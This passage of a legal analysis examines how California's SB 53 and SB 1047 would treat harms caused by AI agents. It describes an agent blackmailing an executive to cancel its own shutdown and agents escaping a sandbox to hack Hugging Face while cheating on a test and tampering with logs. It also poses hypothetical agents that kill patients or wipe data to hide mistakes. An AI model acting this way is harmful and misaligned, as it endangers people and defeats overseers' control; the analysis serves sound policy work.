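In the last case, SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms might still apply, since it doesn't depend on fault.

A lack of explicit reasoning in the logs wouldn't settle the matter for the developer, because juries infer what people knew from the circumstances. Someone who has read the warning "ventilated patients at risk" will have trouble claiming ignorance. The same inference is easier to draw about a model that can explain what low oxygen does to a patient on a ventilator. As models get better at understanding warnings, more of the deaths they cause by ignoring those warnings should fit implied malice rather than look like carelessness.

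The exact number of murders may not matter, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts deaths and serious injuries "arising from a single incident involving" a listed crime and doesn't require every death to be a murder. If the agent understood the danger at one hospital but dismissed the warnings at the other five as faults, all 60 deaths could still count, as long as the whole night was one incident. It probably was, because one agent made one decision to save money.

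A court would probably find that the incident met SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, even though some of the patients were already dying. The developer could argue that if ten of them would have died that night anyway, only 50 deaths count. But homicide law treats shortening a life as causing a death, and a patient who survives with brain damage counts as a serious injury.

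If the warnings also went to an engineer who could have restored the flow by hand, the developer could offer another defense, that the agent had meaningful human oversight. That argument is strong if the engineer was watching the system and decided to wait, but weak if the warnings went to an inbox that nobody read at night.

Whether the incident falls under SB 53's other provisions depends on what the staff did. If nurses told the agent to restore the flow and it refused, or if it locked the manual controls, it was arguably evading its user's control, and the developer wouldn't need to prove or disprove murder. If the only warnings were automatic alarms, the agent didn't disobey anyone. "Cyberattack" is a poor fit because the agent had been given control of the oxygen system through the hospital network.

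The Legislature's findings in SB 53 mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". They support a broad reading of the law, but they can't add involuntary manslaughter to its list of crimes. A developer can therefore leave grossly negligent killings out of its catastrophic risk assessment if no other part of the law covers them. This is risky because the developer has to decide before release, without knowing whether a future agent's logs will show that it was ignorant of the danger or indifferent to it.

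The bills also differ on near misses. If a nurse had noticed the low flow before anyone was harmed, SB 53 would probably not require a report, since a loss of control has to cause death or bodily injury. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The developer could have argued that the hospital network had requested lower costs, though the network had not requested that patients go without oxygen.

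### Fire

Arson is willfully and maliciously setting fire to a building, forest land or other property. Reckless burning, under section 452 of the Penal Code, is causing a fire while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of doing so. SB 1047's open reference to the code covers both crimes, but SB 53 names neither.

SB 53 covers a fatal arson more easily than the hospital deaths because of the felony-murder rule. Under this rule, a person who kills someone while committing certain felonies, including arson, is guilty of first-degree murder without proof of malice. Suppose an agent overheats equipment to burn down a warehouse for the insurance money. It believes the building is empty, but 70 people are sleeping there. If all 70 survive with serious burns, the agent's conduct is arson but not murder. It probably isn't assault either, because the agent didn't know anyone was inside. If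 one of them dies, the conduct is murder, and the other 69 injuries also count toward SB 53's threshold.

Reckless burning isn't one of the felonies covered by the rule, so deaths from it are murder only if there was malice. This matters for utilities. In 2018 a worn part on a Pacific Gas and Electric power line started the Camp Fire, California's deadliest wildfire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully causing a fire.

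If an AI agent had been responsible for the line and neglected it in the same way, SB 1047's open reference would have covered its conduct. SB 53's list would have covered it only if the agent knew that leaving the line in service endangered people's lives. The property losses of well over $1 billion wouldn't have counted under SB 53 without a listed crime or another way to qualify.

### Poison

Section 347 of the Penal Code makes it a felony to willfully put poison or another harmful substance in food, drink, medicine or a water supply, if the person knew or should have known that someone would take it and be harmed. Murder by poison is automatically first-degree, but prosecutors still have to prove that the poisoner had malice.

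Suppose an agent at a bottled-water plant buys a cheap cleaning chemical and leaves residue in the bottles, knowing that it is toxic. If 60 customers die, the murder question depends on whether the agent knew the residue could kill, as in the hospital example. If 200 customers suffer kidney failure but all survive, there is no murder. Attempted murder is not on the list, and it would require an intent to kill, while the agent only meant to save money.

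Assault is also doubtful. Prosecutors could argue that the chemical touched the victims' bodies and injured them. The developer would reply that contaminating a bottle is not using force on anyone, and that the agent had no "present ability" to injure a customer who opened the bottle a week later. A badly cleaned bottle is not a chemical weapon, so SB 53's provision on expert-level assistance with chemical weapons doesn't apply either.

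SB 1047's open reference to the Penal Code covers the 200 injuries under section 347, because the agent deliberately left a substance it knew to be toxic in water that people would drink. The developer's remaining argument, that leaving residue isn't "placing" poison in the water, is weak if the agent chose the chemical, knew it was toxic and skipped the rinse to save time.

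## Break-ins and sabotage of computer systems by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, without being told to, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 covers break-ins without requiring a crime, because it lists "cyberattack" separately from murder, assault, extortion and theft. But the damage was far below the thresholds in both bills, and California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in.

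### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can hack, and had switched off the filters that stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no internet access. They escaped and entered Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and other methods, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

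Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21. OpenAI later attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never released (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned "message board". Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents were on the board between July 7 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

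Accounts of the agents' purpose differ slightly. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the magazine said the agents were looking for the test's answers. Greenblatt reports that they found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Either way, they were trying to cheat on a test, and none of these accounts suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

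### Does a harmless break-in count as a "cyberattack"?

As enacted, SB 53 lists a cyberattack as an alternative to the four crimes, and only the crimes depend on whether the conduct would have been criminal if a human had done it. For a cyberattack, nobody has to identify a statute the agent would have broken or show that it had a criminal state of mind, which matters when an agent's main aim was to pass a test.

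The condition about supervision still applies to a cyberattack. OpenAI's staff had set up the test, but the company missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If those guardrails weren't monitoring the research agents, it is hard to call the supervision meaningful.

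SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", which has two plausible meanings. The broader one is any entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. The narrower one requires an aim such as disrupting or destroying a system, corrupting its data or stealing controlled information, as in one definition in a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

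An agent that breaks in and leaves without doing damage has carried out a cyberattack under the first meaning but probably not under the second. Such a break-in would never reach SB 53's threshold, so the choice of meaning matters only when an intruder causes a disaster by accident. Suppose an agent breaks into a cloud storage company to read one file and accidentally corrupts customers' data worth $1.2 billion. The developer could argue that this was an intrusion and not an attack, because the agent didn't intend to destroy anything.

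SB 53's wording gives that argument some support. Its definition of a critical safety incident refers to "unauthorized access" to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Legislature could have used the same phrase for break-ins by a model but chose "cyberattack."

Courts still seem more likely to adopt the broader meaning. SB 53 calls for liberal construction, and a break-in that destroys $1.2 billion of data is the kind of event the law is about. Attorney General Rob Bonta also uses the word broadly. In the California Department of Justice's release *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said developers must ensure that their models "do not perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", including during testing. He wasn't interpreting the statute, but his usage is relevant because only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties.

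The Hugging Face incident probably meets both definitions. The agents had no permission to enter, and if they were looking for the answers to the test, they were trying to steal information that the test's makers were keeping from them.

### Evading control

SB 53's provision on models evading control applies regardless of whether the conduct would be a crime or a human was supervising. In its statement, OpenAI comes close to admitting that its models evaded control, describing models that "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" and communicated through unauthorized channels.

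"Evading" control normally includes getting away unnoticed, as a prisoner does by climbing the wall while the guards are asleep. A developer could still argue that a model evades control only when it resists a person who is trying to stop it, for example by ignoring a shutdown order, and that an agent that slips through a flaw in its sandbox has only taken advantage of weak security. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment, meaning the models' pursuit of goals their developer didn't intend, as much as a failure of security, which makes that argument harder for OpenAI to use.

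An agent can evade control without leaving a sandbox, and many agents outside a laboratory have no sandbox. If an AI office assistant with internet access breaks into a supplier's database because its user asked for the lowest price, the user may have set no limit for it to evade. The break-in would then be covered only if it counts as a "cyberattack".

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report

Both routes are subject to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". There is no public total for the losses, but a hypothetical $10 million would be 1 percent of SB 53's threshold and 2 percent of SB 1047's. Much of a victim's cost after a break-in is also staff time and investigators' fees, which may not count as property damage.

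The single-incident condition would have been easier to meet. The 700 agents shared one message board and worked on the same test, so a court would probably treat their attack on Hugging Face as one incident. Axios reports that agents also got into other companies' environments, and a developer could argue that each of those break-ins was a separate incident.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

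Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, partly as a concession to opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed narrowing some incident categories to those "that actually result in harm" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

The fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, need not cause harm but must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the breach might not qualify, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation supplied some evidence that they had. Greenblatt reports attempts to tamper with logs, and Mission Local reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its report.

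KQED reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, because the exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this one was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to prove a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue the breach only revealed an existing danger. The state could answer that 700 agents cooperating against an outside company is the sort of evidence the category was written to cover. Snow's conclusion was reasonable in early August, but it is more doubtful after the METR report.

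The public will learn little from the reporting system, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

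Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. Neither claim requires 50 victims or $1 billion in losses. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

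Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI may defeat that claim, but since July large developers cannot easily argue that break-ins by their agents are unforeseeable. A risk assessment under SB 53 has to consider whether such a break-in could be large enough to reach the threshold.

OpenAI has asked for a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That wording sets no threshold and would cover the Hugging Face incident.

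### Computer crime under SB 1047

SB 1047's cyberattack clause covered only critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. A power grid would qualify, but a site that hosts AI models probably wouldn't. The clause counted a "series of attacks", as ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* notes, so losses from separate attacks could be added together.

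For other targets, the bill's open reference brings in three Penal Code offenses:

- **Computer crime (section 502).** This section covers knowingly entering a computer system without permission, copying or deleting data without permission, and disrupting computer services.
- **Vandalism (section 594).** This is malicious damage to someone else's property. It clearly covers a wrecked machine, but it is less certain that deleted data is "property" here.
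- **Theft of trade secrets (section 499c).** The secret must have economic value because it is secret, and the thief must intend to take it from its owner or appropriate it.

The Hugging Face break-in fits section 502 best. Only Hugging Face's permission matters, so OpenAI's instruction to hack within the test is no defense. An agent must also have known that it lacked permission. The attempts to tamper with logs are some evidence of this, since people tend to cover up what they know they shouldn't be doing. But the agents may only have been trying to fool the scoring system.

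SB 1047 counts crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", while section 502 mostly uses the word "knowingly". A developer could argue that crimes requiring only knowledge don't count, because knowledge isn't on SB 1047's list. A court would probably reject this argument, because a person who knows that an act is forbidden is more blameworthy than one who merely risks it, and it would be odd for the bill to leave out the more blameworthy intruder.

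A harmless break-in would also fail the requirement in SB 1047's open reference to the Penal Code that the conduct cause injury or property harm, whatever the threshold. Simple unauthorized access is a minor offense under section 502, where a first violation that causes no injury is punishable only by a fine of up to $1,000.

Wiener nonetheless told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, lists unrequested autonomous behavior and a critical failure of technical controls among the events that developers would have had to report, and both happened here. The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI would have had the same argument as under SB 53, but the extra question of deception would not have arisen.

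SB 1047's other duties might have helped less. In the copy of the bill that CalMatters posted, the checks required before a company uses a model don't apply to use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI could have relied on that exception unless the test was so badly secured that it wasn't "reasonable". The duties that begin before training, including cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down, would still have applied.

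### Sabotage by an agent with permission

An agent can do damage without breaking in if a company has given it a password. Suppose a shipping company makes an agent the administrator of its cloud storage. The agent corrupts some customer records by mistake, then wipes all the records and their backups to hide the mistake. Replacing them costs $1.3 billion.

In *People v. Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a San Francisco network engineer who had locked the city out of its own network by refusing to hand over the passwords. The court held that the ban on disrupting computer services in Penal Code section 502 can apply to an employee who was allowed to use the system. SB 1047's open reference to the Penal Code would therefore cover an AI agent that disrupted a system it was allowed to use.

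SB 53's named crimes don't cover an agent that wipes records to hide its mistake, because the agent took nothing. Whether the deletion is a "cyberattack" again depends on the definition. This time the definition based on access excludes it, because the agent had permission to enter the system, while NIST's definition includes it, because the agent meant to destroy data. The deletion might also count as evading control, since the agent was hiding its mistake from its user. That argument would be weak if the agent had wiped the records only to meet a target for storage costs.

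The table assumes that each act causes enough damage to meet both thresholds.

| What the agent does | Named list | Open reference | "Cyberattack" under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in to read a file and corrupts data by accident | No | Yes, section 502 | Probably |
| Breaks in and copies trade secrets | Yes, theft | Yes, sections 499c and 502 | Yes |
| Breaks in and deletes data | No | Yes, section 502 | Yes |
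| Deletes data on purpose, using its own password | No | Yes, section 502 | Disputed |
| Deliberately wrecks machines it is allowed to run | No | Yes, vandalism | Disputed |
| Deletes data in the honest belief that it should | No | No | Probably not |

The last row may describe the most common accident. Section 502 requires knowledge and vandalism requires malice, so a careless agent with a valid password can destroy any amount of data without committing either crime.

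### What the named list adds

SB 53's list of named crimes adds very little for break-ins. A ransom demand after a hack is extortion, and emptying accounts with a stolen password is theft, but the term "cyberattack" already covers both. If an agent hacks a hospital and kills 60 patients, the developer doesn't need to decide whether that was murder, because the hack is already a cyberattack.

The list could still help if a court gave "cyberattack" a narrow meaning. Section 499c describes taking a trade secret as "theft", so "theft" in SB 53 very likely includes it. Copying passwords may count too, because in *People v. Kwok* (1998) the California Court of Appeal held that secretly copying someone's house key was theft, since the owner lost the exclusive use of it. On that reasoning, the agents that used stolen credentials at Hugging Face may have committed theft even if they read nothing afterward.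 But the stolen property or the damage from the same incident would still have to exceed $1 billion.

SB 53's four named crimes matter most when an agent neither hacks anything nor escapes anyone's control, as when a billing agent sends false invoices or a data center's agent blackmails a dispatcher. None of the four covers destroying property, so if an agent with a valid password wrecks the system it was deployed to run, whether SB 53 covers the sabotage depends on the meaning of "cyberattack" and "evading", which the Legislature did not define.

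## Whose criminal law applies when the conduct happens outside California

Suppose a company in San Francisco develops a model that runs on servers in Virginia. A business in Chicago uses the model as an agent, and the agent blackmails a man in Tokyo. Under SB 1047, whether that was a crime would have depended on California law. The bill's final text referred to "a crime specified in the Penal Code", which in a California bill means California's code, wherever the conduct happens. SB 53 names extortion without citing any code, so a court would have to choose a definition.

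Nothing in SB 53 limits it to harm in California. SB 1047's cyberattack clause protected only infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state", and SB 53 dropped that limit. SB 53 also requires a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency "with jurisdiction". If the person at risk is in Tokyo, that could be the Japanese police.

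### Three readings of SB 53

A court could define the four crimes by California law, by the law of the place where the conduct happened, or by their generic meaning, which is the ordinary definition across most jurisdictions.

Several facts support using California's definitions of the crimes. Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and California courts normally presume that the Legislature uses a legal term in its settled legal sense. The earlier drafts referred to the Penal Code, and nothing on record suggests that legislators wanted to stop relying on California law when they named the crimes instead.

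California's three-strikes law already treats out-of-state conduct this way. A conviction from another state counts as a strike only if the offense had all the elements of a felony on California's lists. But that law expressly refers to offenses that would be punishable "if committed in California", and SB 53 has no such phrase. Its words "including theft by false pretense" also fit this reading poorly, because they would be redundant if the Penal Code supplied the definition.

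The argument for local law is that a crime is always a violation of some government's law. A person who defrauds someone in Ohio has broken Ohio's law, so Ohio's law should decide whether an agent's conduct there "would constitute the crime". This reading also avoids treating conduct as criminal in a place where it is legal. The main weakness of using local law is that an AI agent has no obvious location. In the Tokyo example it could be acting in Virginia, Illinois or Japan, and cloud companies routinely move work between data centers. A developer writing a risk assessment before release would have to consider the criminal law of every place where a customer might use the model.

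The generic meaning fits a statute that names crimes without citing a code, and it keeps the false-pretense phrase from being redundant. New York and Illinois have copied the list, so a shared meaning would also let a developer write one assessment for all three states. However, someone has to write the generic definition, and the usual sources for it differ. For example, the Model Penal Code's definition of assault includes recklessly injuring someone, but California's doesn't.

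### How federal courts read named crimes

Congress has often named state crimes in federal statutes without defining them. The Travel Act of 1961 makes it a federal crime to cross state lines, or use interstate facilities such as the mail, to carry on certain illegal activities. These activities include extortion, bribery and arson "in violation of the laws of the State in which committed".

The leading decision on this wording is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Nardello* (1969). Prosecutors accused the defendants of luring men into compromising sexual situations and demanding money to keep quiet. Pennsylvania's extortion statute applied only to public officials, and the state punished private people for such conduct under its blackmail statutes, so the trial judge dismissed the case.

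The Supreme Court reversed because Congress had relied on the states' prohibitions, whatever the states called them. Indiana classed the same conduct as theft, Kansas as third-degree robbery, Minnesota as coercion and Wisconsin as threats. If the state's label had decided the question, the Travel Act would have applied in Massachusetts but not in those four states. The Court asked whether the conduct was extortion in the general sense and whether the state prohibited it under any name.

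SB 53 contains only the first half of that test, with no equivalent of "the laws of the State in which committed", and its purpose doesn't call for one. Congress passed the Travel Act to help states enforce their own laws against organized crime. SB 53 makes developers disclose risks, and a risk of mass extortion is equally serious whichever state would prosecute it. The comparison with the Travel Act therefore weakens the case for applying local law.

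In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perrin v. United States* (1979), a consulting geologist joined a scheme to exploit confidential exploration data, which an employee stole in return for a share of the profits. Louisiana's law against bribing private employees covered the scheme. The geologist argued that "bribery" in the Travel Act meant only bribing public officials, as it had at common law.

The Court disagreed, holding that undefined words take their "ordinary, contemporary, common meaning" at the time of enactment. By 1961, 14 states had general laws against commercial bribery and another 28 had laws for particular fields, such as sports or banking. SB 53 was enacted in 2025, so a developer couldn't rely on the old rules that only officials commit extortion or that an owner who hands over property because of a lie is not a victim of theft.

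*Perrin* also shows a drawback of relying on local law. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, the United States has no general federal statute against commercial bribery, so whether a private bribe violates the Travel Act can depend on the state.

In *Taylor v. United States* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a statute that did not refer to state law. The statute lengthened prison sentences for people caught with guns after three convictions for crimes such as "burglary". The Court held that "burglary" needed a uniform definition, independent of state labels. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants* quotes the Court's example of a shoplifter, whose crime could count as burglary in California but perhaps not in Michigan. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2017 Categorical Approach*, the Court built its definition from the Model Penal Code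 and the definitions used by most states.

The statute in *Taylor* is the closest match to SB 53 in wording, because both name crimes without defining them. The Court's method applies only partly to SB 53. That method compares the elements of the state crime with those of the generic crime and ignores what the defendant did, whereas SB 53 is about what an agent did or might do.

These decisions interpret federal statutes, and a California court doesn't have to follow them. Federal judges turned to generic meanings largely because they had 50 state codes to choose from and no reason to prefer one. A California judge reading a California statute would probably start with California's code and use its definitions, perhaps checking any that seemed peculiar to the state against the generic meaning.

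### A definition without a prosecution

California usually can't prosecute a person for a killing in Ohio. A developer could therefore argue that an agent that killed 60 people there did nothing that "would constitute the crime of murder" under California law if a human had done it.

Several sections of the Penal Code set California's territorial rules. Section 27 covers anyone who commits a crime wholly or partly within the state. Section 778a also covers people who act in California with intent to commit a crime, if the act leads to that crime in another state or country. So if a man in Sacramento mails a bomb to Nevada and it kills someone there, California can try him for murder.

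If these rules were part of the crime test, the result could depend on where a server is. An agent that blackmailed a man in Nevada might meet the test if it ran on a computer in Sacramento but would not if it ran on one in Reno, even though the model would be equally dangerous.

There are two reasons to leave out the territorial jurisdiction rules. The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" change who acted, but not where the act happened or where a trial would take place. In *People v. Betts* (2005), the California Supreme Court held that territorial jurisdiction concerns a court's authority to hear a case, not the defendant's guilt, so a judge decides it instead of a jury. On that view, jurisdiction is not an element of murder.

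Section 27 of the Penal Code lets California punish people who steal property elsewhere and bring it into the state, if the act would have been larceny, robbery or embezzlement under California law had they done it in California. A court applying that rule to a theft in Arizona uses California's definition of the crime, then decides separately whether California has the authority to punish it.

The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Luna Torres v. Lynch* (2016). Immigration law attached consequences to crimes "described in" a federal arson statute, which applies only to property connected with interstate commerce. Luna Torres had a New York conviction for attempted arson, a crime with no such requirement. The Court counted the conviction anyway, because the commerce requirement only establishes Congress's power to legislate and isn't part of what makes arson wrong.

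The developer's best reply relies on *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), in which the Court read RICO, the federal racketeering statute, to cover crimes abroad only if the underlying criminal statute applied abroad. But RICO refers to acts "indictable" under listed statutes, and a person can't be indicted under a statute that doesn't reach the conduct. SB 53 doesn't refer to indictment or prosecution. It would be odd to apply limits on prosecution to a law that doesn't provide for prosecuting anyone for the agent's conduct.

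The same reasoning applies to SB 1047, whose phrase "a crime specified in the Penal Code" describes a type of conduct. Sixty killings in Ohio would have matched section 187's description of murder even if a California prosecutor could not have brought the case.

### Duties on developers outside California

California courts presume that a state statute doesn't govern events outside the state, unless its language, purpose, subject matter or history shows that the Legislature intended it to. The California Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Oracle, a software company, employed instructors from Arizona and Colorado who sometimes worked in California. The court applied the state's overtime rules to full days they worked in California, but it did not apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to their overtime in other states, even though Oracle had decided at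 its California headquarters not to pay overtime.

SB 53 requires developers to publish documents, send summaries and report incidents, and it refers to the agent's conduct only to describe a risk that the developer must assess. *Sullivan* depended on where the unlawful act happened, and under SB 53 that act is the developer's failure to disclose. *Sullivan* therefore doesn't help a San Francisco company that leaves deaths in Ohio out of its published assessment, because the company broke the law in San Francisco.

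The presumption against extraterritorial application matters more for a company outside the state. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its model and doesn't mention location. If a company in Seattle sells access to Californians, it deploys its model in California, so applying SB 53 to that deployment is at most weakly extraterritorial. If a company in China trains a model and uses it only on its own premises, a court would probably find that the Legislature hadn't meant to regulate it. Many developers publish model weights for anyone to download. A download by a Californian connects the developer to the state less strongly than a sale would, since the developer may have no office or customers there.

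The Constitution's Commerce Clause adds a separate limit, because courts read it to restrict state laws that burden trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. Almost all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law changed how farmers elsewhere kept their pigs. The Supreme Court upheld it. All nine justices rejected an almost automatic rule against state laws with such out-of-state effects, but they disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens on trade against its local benefits.

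SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats companies in and outside California alike, and it requires documents, not a different way of making the product. The choice among the three readings barely affects this question, because California is imposing a disclosure duty on the developer, not punishing a crime in Ohio. A developer with no connection to California would still have a strong objection, since the majority in *Ross* distinguished laws that directly regulate outsiders' transactions elsewhere. The Justice Department's task force on state AI laws has instructions to look for Commerce Clause arguments, among others, so a court may have to consider them.

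The New York State Legislature's amendment bill for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explicitly requires a connection to the state by limiting the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This clause limits which models the law covers, not where their conduct must happen. If a bank in Manhattan uses a model, the law applies to the model's developer, and the risks to assess include a mass killing by that model in Tokyo. The clause doesn't specify whose definition of murder applies.

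The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes a narrower approach in the available text, which predates final passage. It has no general clause on territory, but from January 1, 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois.

### The same blackmail in four legal systems

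The executive in Anthropic's blackmail tests is useful for comparing definitions of extortion because he gives up a decision rather than money. Suppose he cancels the agent's shutdown because it threatens to reveal his affair, and the company's losses are large enough to count under SB 53. A California court would probably call this extortion, since *Fisher* treated a business owner's control over hiring as property.

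New York splits this conduct between two crimes. Larceny by extortion, under section 155.05 of its Penal Law, means making someone hand over property through fear, including fear that the offender will expose a secret. Coercion, under section 135.60, means using the same kinds of fear to make someone do something they have a right not to do. The executive had a right not to cancel the shutdown, so coercion fits. Larceny by extortion is doubtful unless a court treats continued use of the company's servers as property he handed over.

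Illinois's main crime for this conduct is intimidation, which means threatening, without lawful authority, to do one of several listed things in order to make someone act or refrain from acting. One of those things is exposing a person to hatred, contempt or ridicule. The crime is complete when the agent sends the threat, even if the victim doesn't give in. If the agent had demanded and received money, that would also be theft, because Illinois's theft statute covers obtaining property by threat.

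The Hobbs Act is the main federal extortion statute. Its definition of extortion, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Nardello*, requires "obtaining of property from another, with his consent", by force, fear or official power. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the managing partner of an investment firm anonymously emailed the lawyer for New York's state comptroller, threatening to reveal an alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended that the state's pension fund invest with the firm.

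The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Property under the Hobbs Act has to be something that one person can transfer to another, and nobody can acquire a lawyer's right to give his own advice. The Court treated the emails as attempted coercion. The canceled shutdown is very similar, since it also involves an affair and the executive changes a decision that belongs to him and his employer. Prosecutors would have a somewhat easier case under a separate federal statute on interstate threats, which refers to "money or other thing of value".

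California's definition of extortion is almost the same as the Hobbs Act's, and the California Court of Appeal decided *Fisher* in the same year as *Sekhar*, yet the two cases support opposite conclusions. Since January 2018, California's definition has also included "other consideration", which makes it less likely that a California court would adopt the federal limit. The generic meaning is less certain, because the Model Penal Code, like New York's Penal Law, separates theft by extortion, which requires property, from criminal coercion, which doesn't.

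The choice of reading therefore affects the best-documented kind of serious AI misconduct. Under California's definitions, a developer should count an agent's successful blackmail over a shutdown as extortion. Under the generic meaning, the developer could reasonably argue for leaving it out, though the agent's escape from the shutdown might still fall under SB 53's evasion route.

### The same gas leak in four legal systems

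Suppose an agent runs the ammonia cooling system of a large cold-storage warehouse. Pressure builds up one night, and the agent has to choose between an expensive shutdown and venting gas. It estimates a one-in-five chance that wind will carry the gas into a nearby apartment building, and vents it anyway. The gas reaches the building, where 70 sleeping people suffer lasting lung damage. Nobody dies, so murder isn't an issue.

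This probably isn't assault in California. The agent acted deliberately, but recklessness is not enough. California requires knowledge of facts that make harmful contact probable, and a one-in-five chance, though a serious risk, does not make contact probable.

The conduct probably is assault in New York. New York requires an actual physical injury, which California doesn't, but recklessly causing that injury is enough. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarding it. The agent's estimate shows it was aware of the risk, and saving the cost of a shutdown is a poor justification for taking it.

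Illinois defines assault as knowingly putting someone in reasonable fear of a battery, and battery as knowingly causing bodily harm or insulting contact. The residents were asleep and feared nothing, so this was not assault. It wasn't battery either, because in Illinois a person knowingly causes a result only if they are aware that it is practically certain. The offense that fits is reckless conduct, which neither SB 53 nor its copies name.

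Federal law has no single definition of assault. The statute for crimes in places such as national parks and military bases does not define the word, so judges use the common law, and some federal appeals courts have held that recklessness is enough when serious injury results. The agent's conduct would therefore probably be assault under that statute.

If the agent knows that the wind is blowing straight at the apartment building, California and New York would both treat the poison gas release as assault. Illinois would treat it as battery, probably aggravated, but still not as assault, because the victims were asleep. An Illinois court that used its own code's label would therefore have to conclude that the release wasn't "assault".

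Murder law varies less, but the earlier hospital example shows one difference. Suppose the agent that cuts the oxygen knows that patients will very probably suffer brain damage but doesn't realize that any might die, and 60 do. In California, knowing that an act could cause serious injury isn't enough for implied malice. In Illinois, a killing is murder if the offender knows that the act creates a strong probability of death "or great bodily harm". Jurors in any state would find it hard to believe that an agent foresaw brain damage but not death, so the difference would rarely matter.

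The table assumes that the agent had no meaningful supervision and that the harm was large enough. The federal column uses the definitions that would apply to a person within federal jurisdiction.

| What the agent does | California | New York | Illinois | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to reveal an affair, and the victim pays | Extortion | Larceny by extortion | Theft by threat, intimidation | Extortion |
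| Makes the same threat, and the victim cancels a shutdown | Probably extortion | Coercion | Intimidation | Probably not Hobbs Act extortion |
| Vents gas despite a one-in-five risk, and injures 70 sleeping people | Probably no assault | Assault | Reckless conduct | Probably assault |
| Vents gas knowing it will reach the same people | Assault | Assault | Battery | Assault |
| Cuts off oxygen expecting brain damage but no deaths, and 60 people die | Involuntary manslaughter | Manslaughter | Murder | Probably murder |

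### Reading the copied list in New York and Illinois

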